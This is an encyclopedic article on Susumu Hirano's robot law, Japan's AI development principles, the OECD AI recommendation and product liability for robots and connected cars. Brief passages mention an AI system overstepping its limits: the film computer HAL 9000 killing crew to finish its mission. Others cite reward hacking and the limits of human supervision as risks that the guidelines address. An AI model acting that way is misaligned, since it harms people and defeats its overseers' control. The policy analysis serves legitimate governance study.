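# Susumu Hirano on robot law and Japan's AI governance principles

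## Who Susumu Hirano is and what he means by robot law

Susumu Hirano (born 1961) is a Japanese law professor at Chuo University in Tokyo. He works on product liability, internet law and the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), and he wrote *Robot Law: Toward Coexistence of AI and Humans*, a Japanese-language introduction that first appeared in 2017. Between 2016 and 2019 he helped draft AI principles, first for the Japanese government and then at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris. He uses "robot law" to mean the study of how the law should treat machines that sense, decide and act. He worries most that such machines may behave in ways their makers and users cannot direct or foresee, which he calls uncontrollability, and that people may be unable to find out why, which he calls opacity.

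### From product liability to robots

Before turning to robots, Hirano worked on product liability, the law on who pays when a defective product injures someone. He earned a law degree at Chuo in 1984 and joined Fuji Heavy Industries, the maker of Subaru cars, where he worked in the legal department on product-liability suits and contract negotiations abroad. In 1989 the company sent him to Cornell Law School in New York State. According to his 2025 syllabus for *AI・ロボット法* ("AI and Robot Law"), he studied American product liability there until May 1991 under James A. Henderson Jr., who later co-drafted the Restatement on the subject, a summary of case law that American judges often rely on. Hirano earned a master's degree (LL.M.) in 1990 and, according to the biography in his slides *SOFTLAW V. HARDLAW*, joined the New York bar in April 1991.

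Hirano's American training still influences his views. In Chuo University's profile *AI・ロボット規制の問題に解決策を導きたい* (roughly, "I want to help solve the problems of regulating AI and robots"), he urges Japan to adopt the American test for defective design, under which a design is defective if the maker unreasonably failed to use a safer one.

He came to his other subject through telecommunications. He worked briefly at two Tokyo law offices before joining the NTT group in 1995. He published a book on electronic commerce and cyberlaw in 1999 and was general counsel of the mobile operator NTT DoCoMo from October 2000 to September 2004. He then became a professor in Chuo's Faculty of Policy Studies. In April 2019 he became founding dean of the university's Faculty of Global Informatics, which teaches information technology and law together.

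Hirano was working on robots years before deep learning set off the present wave of AI. He was on the economy ministry's Robot Policy Study Group in 2005 and 2006, according to the author's note to the enlarged edition of his *ロボット法* (*Robot Law*, 2019), and in March 2006 he published an article on robots, safety and product liability. Judging by the article's title, he began with a problem he knew from Fuji Heavy Industries, the safety of a manufactured machine. In January 2017 he spoke at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington. Chuo University's *Prof. Hirano gives speech at Carnegie Endowment in D.C* (2017), a news item from the following month, listed robot law among his main research interests, along with American torts and contracts.

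### Why he compares robot law with cyberlaw

Hirano likes to open with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's remark that science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom. The remark appears near the start of his February 2018 slides, which the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published as *ロボットの製造物責任* (2018) ("Product Liability for Robots"). He then compares robotics to the internet. Like the American law professors Michael Froomkin and Ryan Calo, he argues that both technologies transform society, and that lawyers, who once had to develop cyberlaw for the internet, now have a similar job to do for robots.

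The comparison is useful mostly because of where it fails. Hirano takes that point from Calo's 2015 article *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, in which Calo writes that robotics combines "the promiscuity of information with the capacity to do physical harm". Information is easy to copy and can travel anywhere, but it can't physically injure people on its own, whereas a robot running on that information can.

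This matters for product liability because Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 applies only to movable things that have been manufactured or processed, which excludes information alone. American law is similar. Most courts refuse to impose strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for false information because they fear for free speech, though some have made an exception for maps and navigational charts. But according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications slides, product liability applies once the information is inside a machine and a defect in that machine injures someone. Hirano adds that a company cannot limit its liability for bodily injury. His example is the connected car, where a security hole that might only lose users their data on a website could kill them. In 2015 researchers showed that they could hack a Jeep Cherokee remotely.

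This is a good reason to want something beyond cyberlaw, but it applies to only some of what Hirano now studies. He has also become a critic of software that screens job applicants, which has no moving parts and can't physically injure anyone. His course now has "AI" in its title, though the textbook is still called *Robot Law*.

The field is international. Froomkin wrote the introduction to the 2016 collection *Robot Law*, which Hirano quotes, and its sequel, Calo, Froomkin and Thomasen's *Robot Law: Volume II*, covers legal, ethical and social problems of robots and automated systems. In Japan the term needs more explaining. In a 2021 review of Hirano's book, *＜書評＞平野晋『ロボット法』*, Kento Ikeda warns that most people who hear "robot law" will picture a statute. Ikeda writes that the subject is too new for that and for now exists as an area of research.

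Some lawyers doubt how far such research can go. Takato Natsui of Meiji University begins *アシモフの原則の終焉* (2017) ("The End of Asimov's Principles") with the premise that law is a device for controlling things through norms, so it is pointless to discuss norms for something nobody can control. In his view, people need to know whether robots are controllable before they debate robot law. This seems to be a problem for Hirano, who names uncontrollability as one of the two greatest risks.

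The difficulty shrinks because Hirano writes his guidelines for developers. A legislature can bind the people who build dams even though it cannot control a flood. His syllabus describes the aim of the course as preventive law, in which students first learn the dangers and then look for legal precautions to take before harm occurs. Natsui's premise remains a problem only for a machine that no design choice could keep in check, since rule-makers could then regulate little beyond the decision to build it.

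### Uncontrollability and opacity

In the Chuo University profile, Hirano uses "uncontrollability" to mean that an AI system behaves differently from what its developer intended, and "opacity" to mean that the cause of this behaviour is unknown. He also names discriminatory judgement as a problem and mentions a conversational AI that used discriminatory language until its operator suspended the service. That case would also fit his definition of uncontrollability, since the company presumably did not want the system to use such language.

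Read strictly, the profile's wording limits opacity to cases where something has gone wrong. Hirano gave a wider and more useful definition in an interview, Science Portal's *The AI Act, Part 2: Addressing the Challenge of AI Uncontrollability* (2026). He defined opacity as the difficulty of understanding why a system produced a particular prediction, recommendation or decision, either because the process is too complex to interpret or because the training data are unknown. Under this definition, even a good recommendation can be opaque.

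The wider definition also shows that a system can have one of the two properties without the other. A program that grades application forms might always give the same form the same grade. It is under control because its users can predict what it will do, but it is opaque because they don't know which answers lowered the grade. A delivery robot might swerve into a pedestrian, and engineers might trace the swerve to a faulty sensor a week later. The robot was out of control, since nobody foresaw the swerve or could stop it, but it turned out not to be opaque because the engineers could fully explain what happened.

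Japan's early policy work also treated opacity and loss of control as separate risks. Tatsuya Kurosaka of Keio University presented the ministry's risk list to an OECD forum in November 2016, and his slides accompany Hirano's report on the meeting, *OECD (経済協力開発機構) 技術予測フォーラム 報告* (2016). Kurosaka lists "opacification", in which people struggle to control a system properly because its algorithm has become opaque, separately from "control loss", in which the system runs away. So opacity can cause a loss of control, but it is not the only cause. By March 2025 Hirano was making finer distinctions. His slides *AI法案とAI制度研究会* (2025) ("The AI Bill and the AI System Study Group") contrast trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and list uncontrollable, unforeseeable and opaque as separate failings, along with unaccountable, inaccurate, unfair and unsuited to the task.

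In the Science Portal interview, Hirano objects to robotic weapons because of both uncontrollability and opacity, and the distinction matters in practice. If nobody can reliably predict what a weapon will do, it may fire on civilians or its own side. If its decisions are also opaque, nobody may be able to work out how to correct it afterwards, which makes another accident more likely.

For teaching, though, Hirano prefers films. His paper *汎用ＡＩのソフトローと〈法と文学〉* ("Soft Law for General-Purpose AI, and Law and Literature") uses *RoboCop* (1987) to illustrate only uncontrollability. In the film, a prototype security robot malfunctions during a presentation to the manufacturer's board and shoots a young executive dead. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), illustrates both properties. HAL is willing to kill the astronauts to complete the mission to Jupiter. The crew did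 not intend that, and Hirano still asks his students why HAL did it. He also sees in HAL the frame problem, the difficulty a machine has in telling which of countless facts matter to its task.

Hirano uses films because, he writes, people cannot think of a safeguard against a danger they cannot picture, and would not pay for one even if they could think of it. A student who only memorises "AI lacks controllability" will pass the exam without seeing why anyone should spend money on the problem. He also points out that American law schools have long taught through invented cases.

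Some in industry oppose this method. In *AI's ELSI*, slides on the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' website, Hirano cites the AI company Preferred Networks and the business federation Keidanren for the view that fiction, especially *The Terminator*, should be kept out of the debate because it depicts hypothetical technology. His paper quotes the head of an AI start-up who feared that such stories would distract from realistic risks.

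Hirano concedes part of this. He would allow a story only where its value as evidence exceeds the unfair prejudice it creates, a test he adapts from Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence. His version is stricter than the original, which lets a judge exclude evidence only if the prejudice substantially outweighs its value. By that standard, HAL is acceptable as an illustration of what the two words mean. But the film is no evidence of how often real systems will behave like HAL, and an argument for costly precautions needs some estimate of that too.

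In Science Portal's *The AI Act, Part 1* (2026), Hirano distinguishes hard law, which is binding and backed by legal sanctions, from soft law, which consists of principles and guidelines that carry no legal penalty. He has mostly proposed soft law for AI, arguing that overly strict rules would hold back the technology.

### The book and its reception

Kobundo, a Tokyo publisher, released *Robot Law* in November 2017 and enlarged editions in October 2019 and May 2024. It advertised the 339-page 2019 edition as Japan's first introduction to the subject. The *ロボット法* notice at Hosei University introduces the book with three questions about what happens if a robot harms someone, rebels or acquires feelings. It describes Hirano as organizing the legal issues around uncontrollability and opacity.

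Hirano's syllabus, for a compulsory second-year course, follows the 2024 edition chapter by chapter. The introduction explains why the field is necessary. Chapter 1 covers Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and the legal debate about them. The laws require a robot not to harm humans, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Chapter 2 covers the origins and culture of robots, and whether lawyers should avoid science fiction analogies in their arguments. Chapter 3 defines robots and describes their characteristics. Chapter 4 covers the kinds of robots and the legal problems of each, as well as the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whom a runaway vehicle should hit.

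Chapter 5 is titled "The core of robot law". Hirano gives it three of the fourteen classes, mostly on product liability, which he takes from an outline through the detailed rules to court cases. In Ikeda's summary, uncontrollability and opacity matter most in this chapter. Chapter 6 covers robots with emotions and the problem of consciousness, and chapter 7 covers the AI principles that Japan and other countries have drawn up.

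Hirano's cross-references to the book explain a few of its claims in more detail. On page 109 of the first edition, he says that the popular image of robots comes first and influences the machines that people then build. He also describes how human-rights groups have invoked *The Terminator* and similar films in the international debate on autonomous weapons, which annoys those who favour such weapons. The style is informal for a law book. Hirano writes π and Δ, the American law-school shorthand for plaintiff and defendant, where Japanese authors would usually write "Party A" and "Party B". Science Portal cites this as one of the reasons the book is easy for scientists to read.

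Ikeda, then a doctoral student in human sciences at Osaka University, had expected an argument about how the law on robots should change, but found a large collection of court cases, principles and guidelines from Japan and abroad. He says the book is sketchy in places and explains too little for an introduction, and takes up too many points of view to go deep into any of them as a specialist work. He thinks Hirano should have narrowed the subject. But he also sees the breadth as a strength, because hardly anyone knows the field (he had not heard of it himself) and its first task is to make people aware of the problem. He ends up calling the book a must for beginners, despite having found it too thin as an introduction. Both judgements are believable from a newcomer, who can tell when an explanation is missing and still value a broad overview. They are weaker evidence of how a specialist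 in product liability would judge the chapter on that subject.

Ikeda most admires a polemical passage in which Hirano responds to critics who say that demanding respect for human rights, transparency, safety and accountability will stifle robot development. He says that these demands are common sense and that the critics lack it, and he reminds Japanese readers of what nuclear technology did to their country in the war and again after the 2011 earthquake. The passage is strong, but the nuclear example proves less than Ikeda believes. It shows that a technology can do terrible harm, but not that any particular rule for robots would hinder development only slightly. Hirano himself accepts, in the Chuo University profile, that regulation can be strict enough to slow technical progress.

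## Drafting AI principles and testing them on hard cases

### The eight principles of 2016

In April 2016 the information and communications ministers of the G7 countries met in Takamatsu, Japan, where the host government presented eight draft principles for AI developers. The ministers agreed to go on discussing them with help from the OECD. The principles came from experts advising the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), and Hirano was one of them. That October MIC opened a larger panel, the Conference toward AI Network Society (AIネットワーク社会推進会議). Hirano chaired its subcommittee on research and development (R&D) principles, which had to turn the eight into guidelines that other countries might accept. They ask developers to observe:

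1. Transparency: make sure that people can verify and explain how the system behaves.
2. User assistance: support users and give them suitable opportunities to choose.
3. Controllability: make sure that humans can control the system.
4. Security: make the system robust and reliable.
5. Safety: take care that it does not endanger the life or body of users and third parties.
6. Privacy: take care that it does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties.
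7. Ethics: respect human dignity and individual autonomy in R&D.
8. Accountability: answer to users and other stakeholders.

### The school bus case

Hardly anyone would object to these principles in the abstract. At the subcommittee's first meeting, on 8 November 2016, Hirano tested them on a case in which every choice is bad. His slides, *AI-NW研究開発８原則とロボット工学３原則* (2016) ("The Eight AI-Network R&D Principles and the Three Laws of Robotics"), call it the "bridge problem". He took it from American writing on self-driving cars, which traces it to a 2012 *New Yorker* piece by the psychologist Gary Marcus.

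A self-driving car with one occupant is on a bridge when a school bus suddenly comes out in front of it. If the car goes straight, 30 to 40 children and the bus driver die. If it turns right, its occupant dies. Utilitarians, who judge an act by its total effect on welfare, would have the car turn. Hirano reports a common view that manufacturers would rather have it go straight, presumably because few people would buy a car that might sacrifice them.

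He then goes through the principles. Transparency matters because a manufacturer might secretly design the car to always protect its occupant, whatever happens to the people on the bus, and the AI may be so complex that nobody learns why the car took that course. User assistance matters because the manufacturer might make "go straight" a default that the occupant cannot change, although some occupants would rather die than kill a busload of children. Under ethics and accountability, Hirano only asks whether going straight is morally right, whether society would accept it, and whether anyone could call it responsible.

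So a manufacturer that follows the principles should not decide in secret or ignore the user's wishes, but it still doesn't know which way the car should go. Hirano also doesn't address the difficulty that user assistance protects the occupant's choice but not the children on the bus, because they are not users.

Hirano concludes that the safety principle, as it stood in 2016, did not answer the problem, although it looks like the right one for a question of life and death. It covered both users and third parties without ranking them, so it gave no basis for choosing between going straight, which kills third parties, and turning, which kills the user.

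Asimov's First Law fails in the same way. It forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm, so a robot driver would break it on either course. Hirano compares this driver to the robot in Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround", but the likeness is loose. The robot in the story runs in circles because its duty to obey an order conflicts with its duty to protect itself. A stricter ranking of the laws would have freed it, but no ranking can help the car, because the contradiction is within a single law. The "Zeroth Law" that Asimov added in 1985, which forbids a robot to harm humanity, does not help either, because neither crash threatens humanity as a whole.

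The First Law is an absolute ban, while the Japanese principle is only a request that developers take care. A carmaker could take every care and still build a car that kills someone on a bridge. The safety principle would have given the carmaker no guidance, but the carmaker would not clearly have broken it, whatever a court later decided about negligence.

Hirano used the exercise to warn the subcommittee that principles can be ambiguously worded and can conflict with each other. "Injure a human being" could include hurting someone's feelings, which is the premise of Asimov's story "Liar!" (1941). "Ethics" could mean utilitarianism or deontology, which judges acts by duties rather than results, and the two often lead to different conclusions. As an example of conflicting principles, Hirano gives safety and privacy, citing an article by the American law professor Eugene Volokh. A car that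 films its driver to check for drowsiness, for instance, is safer but less private.

The bridge case works well as a test of the principles' wording. Hirano used it in just a few slides to show that a committee could agree on all eight principles and still disagree about what a car should do. The case is artificial, since it leaves the car no chance to brake, and it doesn't show how often real cars will face such a choice.

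### How eight principles became nine

In an issues paper of December 2016, MIC's secretariat recorded Hirano's warning about conflicting principles and asked whether the guidelines should rank the principles by priority. It suggested that ranking might not be necessary if the opening section included an instruction to balance the values and interests at stake.

The draft guidelines that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published on 28 July 2017 follow that suggestion. They set no order of priority among the principles and call for a proper balance of benefits and risks, but the commentary on safety now deals with cases like the school bus. Under it, developers of a system that decides whose life to protect first in an accident should try to explain the design and their reasons to users and other stakeholders. A carmaker could therefore choose either course on the bridge,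 provided it was open about the choice. That is better than a hidden default, but it still leaves the decision to the company, and the families of the children on the bus might learn of it only after the crash.

The 2017 draft also has a ninth principle, collaboration, under which developers should pay attention to whether their systems can connect and work with others. The secretariat proposed it to bring out the benefits of networked AI, since most of the original eight dealt with risks. Hirano had told the full conference in October 2016 that connections between AI systems would be important and that the guidelines should take them into account. Other members made similar points, and the record doesn't show that the principle came from any one member.

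Less obviously, several principles became weaker. In 2016 developers were to "ensure" transparency, controllability and security, and to be accountable. In 2017 they only had to "pay attention" to the first three and "endeavour" to be accountable. According to a footnote, transparency does not mean publishing algorithms, source code or training data.

The commentary is more concrete. To deal with uncontrollability, it recommends testing a system in a laboratory or other closed environment before release. It also suggests that humans, or other AI systems they trust, should supervise the system and be able to stop it, disconnect it from the network or repair it. One risk to look for is reward hacking, in which a system formally achieves its goal but defeats the developer's purpose.

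The drafters made the guidelines non-binding because AI was still developing and they thought it too early to aim for regulation. AI services also cross borders, so they wanted guidelines that many countries could share. They promised not to overburden developers or favour any particular technology, and they excluded research in closed environments out of respect for academic freedom. The secretariat had earlier suggested three incentives: conditions for public procurement, voluntary certification by third parties, and reduced liability for people who used certified AI. None of these is in the July 2017 draft.

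Some developers objected anyway. At a joint meeting of two subcommittees on 20 July 2017, an adviser to a global computer company argued that even voluntary guidelines would in practice restrict or discourage research, because companies would feel bound to comply. The worry is reasonable, since MIC did want companies to comply. But by then the draft mostly asked developers to pay attention and make an effort, which seems unlikely to stop much research.

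Preferred Networks made a more precise objection in an opinion it submitted to the Cabinet Office in May 2018. MIC had defined AI software as software that changes its own output or program in use, by learning from data or in similar ways. The company pointed out that this covers many ordinary programs, such as a Japanese keyboard that reorders its suggestions based on what the user has typed. In its view, rules that broad should be called principles for information systems in general. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but not a reason to reject the nine principles.

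### From Tokyo to the OECD and back

Guidelines for developers could not cover everything, because a system that learns keeps changing after it leaves the developer. Hirano had asked the conference in 2016 to consider users as well. The conference's *報告書2018* (2018) ("Report 2018") proposed ten principles for the use of AI: proper use, proper training data, collaboration, safety, security, privacy, dignity and autonomy, fairness, transparency, and accountability. A study group on AI governance chaired by Hirano helped develop them into guidelines in 2019.

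Fairness, which in 2017 was part of the commentary on ethics, became a separate principle. Controllability disappeared from the headings, although it addresses one of Hirano's two main worries. This makes some sense because users cannot redesign a system, and under the principle of proper use they are still expected to divide work sensibly between people and AI. On opacity, the 2018 report raised the idea of storing the inputs and outputs of self-driving cars so that investigators could find the cause of an accident. In the bridge case, these records could help explain the car's choice afterwards, but they would not help the car make it.

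The Cabinet Office was meanwhile preparing principles for society as a whole. Its council first met in May 2018, and the government adopted the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* on 29 March 2019. The seven principles are human-centredness; education and literacy; privacy; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; and innovation. Hirano sat on the council. In his paper on soft law for general-purpose AI, he writes that he was the first drafter to propose a passage saying that AI developers need some grounding in ethics, the social sciences and the humanities. He hoped the passage would also encourage them to learn from fiction.

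The G7 mentioned MIC's draft guidelines in annexes to its ministerial statements in September 2017 and March 2018. The OECD then set up an expert group, AIGO, to prepare a recommendation on AI. According to the MIC conference's *報告書2019（案）* (2019) ("Report 2019, draft"), Japan's members were Hirano and Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo, who chaired the conference. AIGO met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, first in Paris, and the OECD adopted the recommendation on 22 May 2019.

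The OECD's AI recommendation contains five principles for trustworthy AI: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. It also makes recommendations to governments. In June 2019 the G20, chaired by Japan, adopted AI principles that drew on the OECD's.

The conference's report traces the OECD's work back to Japan's proposal at Takamatsu and describes the conference as an active contributor. The G7 annexes support the claim that Japan helped start the discussion, but they don't show how much of the OECD text came from Japan. Transparency and accountability appear in both the Japanese and OECD principles, but by 2019 they were also in lists by the engineers' association IEEE and the European Commission's expert group, so the overlap is weak evidence of Japanese influence.

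In Japan, MIC and the economy ministry combined their guidance for companies in the AI Business Guidelines. Their panels met on 14 March 2024 to settle version 1.0, after receiving nearly 4,000 public comments. According to the minutes, 総務省's *合同会議 議事概要* (2024) ("Summary of the Joint Meeting"), one member said that businesses thought there were too many demands. Hirano praised the new checklist because readers could see the important items at a glance and look up the details elsewhere. He also wanted the record to state that AI must obey existing law.

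Hirano thus took part at almost every stage, but very little of the wording can be traced to him:

| Text | Hirano's role | Wording credited to him |
|---|---|---|
| Eight principles, 2016 | Member of MIC's expert panel | None known |
| Draft R&D guidelines, 2017 | Chair of the R&D principles subcommittee | None known |
| Human-centric principles, 2019 | Member of the Cabinet Office council | Passage on the humanities and social sciences, by his own account |
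| OECD recommendation, 2019 | One of two Japanese members of AIGO | None known |
| Utilization guidelines, 2019 | Chair of the AI governance study group | None known |
| AI Business Guidelines, 2024 | Vice-chair of the MIC conference and chair of the study group | None known |

The "New Eight Principles of Robot Law", sometimes credited to Hirano, are most likely the work of Fumio Shimpo, a Keio University law professor who sat on the R&D principles subcommittee with him. Shimpo wrote about basic principles for robots in *The Principal Japanese AI and Robot Law* (2018). The New Eight Principles are separate from the eight that Japan took to the G7, which Hirano presented in 2016 as the ministry's.

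### Should the principles cover AGI?

The sharpest dispute in the MIC conference was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. The 2017 draft mainly concerns the specialised AI then in use, but a footnote allows it to cover AGI that changes its output or program by learning or similar means. The computer company's adviser wanted AGI left out. He argued that nobody knew what it would be like or what risks it would bring, so the conference could wait until it was a realistic prospect.

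The members discussed this on 25 July 2017, and Hirano's paper reproduces the minutes. Hirano objected that excluding AGI would leave its developers free to ignore all nine principles. Takehiro Ohya, a legal philosopher at Keio, argued that the company's point about uncertainty was a reason to include AGI, because a very uncertain technology is normally included and then taken out once it has proved safe. He also warned that companies might call their products AGI to escape the guidelines. An executive from another company saw no harm in including AGI, because the guidelines were voluntary and open to revision. The conference kept AGI in the guidelines.

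Hirano later attributed the opposing view to Preferred Networks and Keidanren as well. In his 2021 slides, *AI's ELSI*, he summarizes it as the claim that AGI is only a hypothesis and so should not be subject even to soft law, before trying to refute it. But Preferred Networks did not ask for AGI to be exempt from soft law in its 2018 opinion. It called AGI a hypothesis with no visible technical path, but granted that discussing it had "a certain meaning", a concession that Hirano omits from the quotation in his paper. In the passage he quotes from Keidanren, the organization complains about alarm over technology that is nowhere in sight, but doesn't ask for an exemption either. Of the documents he quotes at length, only the computer company's remarks contain that demand.

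Hirano replies that a case can be useful even if it is imaginary. He bases part of this reply on the invented cases used in American law schools, a method he traces to Christopher Columbus Langdell's contracts course at Harvard in 1870. Privacy lawyers also cite Orwell's Big Brother, and writers on robot ethics cite Asimov.

His best example is the film *Elysium* (2013), in which robot police and a robot probation officer treat a factory worker unfairly because of his criminal record. Hirano connects it to software that American courts were already using to help decide sentences and parole, which critics accused of bias against Black defendants. People can check this kind of problem against real cases, but there were none for AGI.

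In a note to the paper, Hirano also lists the usual objections to stories: they may be unrepresentative, one-sided and emotional, and nobody can verify them. He adds that his article *Robot Law and Storytelling* (2018) discusses criticism of legal storytelling from Richard Posner, an American judge and scholar. Hirano helped publish Posner's book on law and literature in Japanese.

Posner is nevertheless Hirano's main authority on who should set the rules. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner argues that scientists want to advance knowledge more than they want to protect society from science, and that policymakers have the opposite priorities. He thinks safety isn't scientists' job and sometimes competes with it, though he doesn't accuse them of indifference. This is a good reason not to let developers write the guidelines alone, but it has no bearing on whether AGI is possible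 or how soon it might arrive.

Hirano is less fair when he discusses motives. He suggests that companies attack science fiction because warnings about AI are bad for profits. He discounts the optimism of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, because Hassabis works for a company that wants to develop AI. In the same passage he cites Elon Musk's warnings without considering what Musk, as head of Tesla, might gain from them.

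Hirano's strongest argument is that regulators who wait until AGI is close will have to improvise, and he doubts that they would be ready in time. Including AGI in voluntary guidelines places little burden on developers, so even a small chance of its arrival would justify doing so. It is harder to say whether the guidelines would do much good, because they ask developers to attend to human supervision as far as the technology allows, which may not be very far when a system is as capable as its supervisors.

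Later progress has undermined the claim that no path to AGI was visible. By 2026 a single general-purpose model could write software, prove new theorems and carry out long tasks with little help. That year Hirano said the state should monitor for the arrival of AGI. The 2017 guidelines had recommended only continued discussion of how to define AI as the technology developed.

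## Who is liable when a robot or self-driving car causes harm

Under the AI principles, developers should take care, but who pays when a machine injures someone depends on tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, and especially on product liability. Some lawyers fear that these rules will not work for machines whose behaviour nobody can foresee.

### The liability gap

Hirano outlined their argument to MIC's subcommittee in his November 2016 slides. It runs roughly as follows:

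1. An uncontrollable robot acts autonomously, or in ways that emerge without anyone having designed them, so its designers, programmers and manufacturer cannot foresee the accident.
2. People are negligent only if they could have foreseen the harm.
3. The law also requires a close enough link between conduct and harm, which American lawyers call proximate cause, and unforeseeable harm breaks that link.
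4. So nobody is liable, and the victim bears the loss.

Hirano presents this "liability gap" as a problem that others have raised. The first step in the argument is the weakest, because a carmaker can foresee that a car that learns will sometimes misjudge a situation and hit someone, even if it can't foresee every manoeuvre. Courts often require no more than that. In his 2018 slides for the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Hirano cites a Florida case, *Tieder v. Little* (1987), to show how broadly proximate cause can apply. A runaway car had pinned a student against a brick wall, which collapsed and killed her. The appeal court let her parents sue over the wall's design, although nobody could have predicted that chain of events.

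Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has suggested another answer in its *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), which deals partly with AI that acts without a human making the final decision. For such systems, the guidance draws on Supreme Court rulings about cash machines. In 2003 the court held that a bank that had paid out to the wrong person was free of negligence only if it had done what it could to prevent unauthorised withdrawals in setting up and running the whole system. By analogy, a court would ask whether a company had introduced and run its robot carefully, not whether anyone could have foreseen the specific movement that caused the harm.

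The cash machine rulings were not tort cases, so courts may reject the analogy. Even if they accept it, a company that took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing for a freak accident.

### Defect instead of fault

Product liability can avoid this problem because the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Under Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994, a manufacturer must pay if a defect in its product injures someone or damages their property. A product is defective if it lacks the safety it ordinarily should provide, given its nature, its foreseeable use, the time of delivery and other circumstances. A robot that swerves into a pedestrian may be defective even if its maker did not know it would swerve.

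Hirano has long complained that the test is vague. In a 2012 lecture in Paris, he asked whether it was as "vague, abstract, and primitive" as the American rule of the 1960s and the European directive of 1985, even though Japan had legislated much later. A government official had told the Diet in 1994 that the standard was the safety an ordinary person expects, and that "ordinary person" covered both manufacturers and consumers. This gives engineers little guidance, because manufacturers and consumers may expect different levels of safety.

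American law is more specific. The 1998 Restatement on product liability recognises three kinds of defect:

- **Manufacturing defect:** the product departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care.
- **Design defect:** a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks, and without it the product is not reasonably safe.
- **Warning defect:** reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced the foreseeable risks, and without them the product is not reasonably safe.

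Hirano concedes that Japanese courts and scholars use the same three categories, so his complaint is more about the Act's wording than about legal practice. But practice is not very predictable either. In a 2012 case about konjac jelly, a sweet on which people have choked, the Osaka High Court considered how consumers saw the product when it found no defect.

The American categories also bring back the question of foreseeability, because design and warning defects cover only foreseeable risks. In *AI's ELSI*, his 2021 slides for the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Hirano argues that both are close to negligence, since the maker is liable for unreasonably failing to choose a safer design or to warn. Only manufacturing defects bring liability without fault, but they are the least likely to help a robot's victim, because every copy of a program is identical and any danger usually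 comes from its design.

In Japan, a manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time of delivery could not have revealed the defect. According to METI's guidance, no Japanese court has accepted this defence, but one could do so for the first time in a case involving AI. Product liability therefore reduces the number of cases in which no one is liable, but does not eliminate them.

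It also leaves the victim with a lot to prove. Masato Nakamura, a lawyer who leads a group representing victims of defective products, told Japan's Consumer Commission in December 2025 that everyone had expected this when the Act was passed. Lawyers and academics had asked for rules presuming that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, but the government preferred to let judges draw such inferences case by case.

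Causation can be hard to prove even when the defect is clear. METI imagines an AI that inspects bags for foreign objects. It should detect 90% of them but detects only 70%, and an object it missed injures a buyer. Out of 100 objects, this system misses 30, while an adequate one would miss 10. If the adequate system would catch everything this one catches, the poor accuracy explains 20 of the 30 misses. The buyer can then show a two-in-three chance that the poor accuracy caused the injury. That may not satisfy Japanese courts, which require a high degree of probability. In cases about mercury poisoning at Minamata, some courts instead scaled damages to the probability of causation, but METI expects this solution to have limited use for AI.

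### A hacked car under three tests

Hirano compares the main ways of proving a defect by applying them to a connected car that injures someone after being hacked.

The older American test is whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. For the hacked car, the question is whether consumers should expect it to withstand the attack. Hirano thinks the answer will depend on public opinion and perhaps on the state of engineering.

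The consumer expectations test works best in simple cases. In *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), a passenger who had fallen on a bus blamed the lack of a handrail, and the California Supreme Court let the jury decide without expert evidence. Most jurors have ridden on a bus, but few know how well a car's software can resist an attack. The test could also favor manufacturers with bad security, since people who expect every computer to be hacked would not expect a car to be safe from hacking.

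Hirano prefers the test of a reasonable alternative design. The victim has to propose a design that would have stopped the attack, and the court weighs its costs against its benefits. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a security fix costs 20,000 yen per car and removes a 1 in 10,000 risk of a 300 million yen loss. Removing that risk is worth 30,000 yen per car (300 million divided by 10,000). The result depends on whether the fix creates dangers of its own:

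| Illustrative figures per car | Fix adds no new dangers | Fix adds new dangers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Price of the fix | 20,000 yen | 20,000 yen |
| Expected loss from new dangers | 0 yen | 15,000 yen |
| Total cost | 20,000 yen | 35,000 yen |
| Expected loss from hacking removed | 30,000 yen | 30,000 yen |
| Result | Omitting the fix looks unreasonable | Original design passes |

In the right-hand column, the fix still makes the car safer overall, but the added safety is worth only 15,000 yen, which is less than the fix's price. A security check that sometimes delayed the brakes might be such a fix. Hirano's real example is *Dawson v. Chrysler* (1980), in which a police officer's car slid sideways into a pole. A stiffer frame might have protected him, but Chrysler argued that it would have made other kinds of crash more dangerous.

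Hirano quotes James Henderson, his former teacher, and Aaron Twerski, who insist that a victim who thinks of a better design with hindsight must also show that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Otherwise a maker could lose a case for omitting a safety feature that would have spoiled the product for most buyers.

This is a clearer test than "the safety that the product ordinarily should provide", but it depends on figures that a victim rarely has. If the risk of a successful attack were 1 in 20,000, removing it would be worth only 15,000 yen, less than the 20,000-yen cost of the fix. The manufacturer is far more likely than the victim to know the actual risk.

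Under the malfunction doctrine, a court can infer a defect without the calculation or proof of a specific fault if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident and other causes do not fully explain it. For the hacked car, Hirano would ask whether the car was fairly new, whether similar accidents had happened, and whether the owner had kept up with maintenance and software updates.

The doctrine seems better suited to a car that swerves for no apparent reason than to a hacked car. The hacker is an obvious alternative cause, and a determined hacker may break into even a well-designed system, so the attack alone is weak evidence of a defect. Several successful attacks through the same vulnerability would be stronger evidence.

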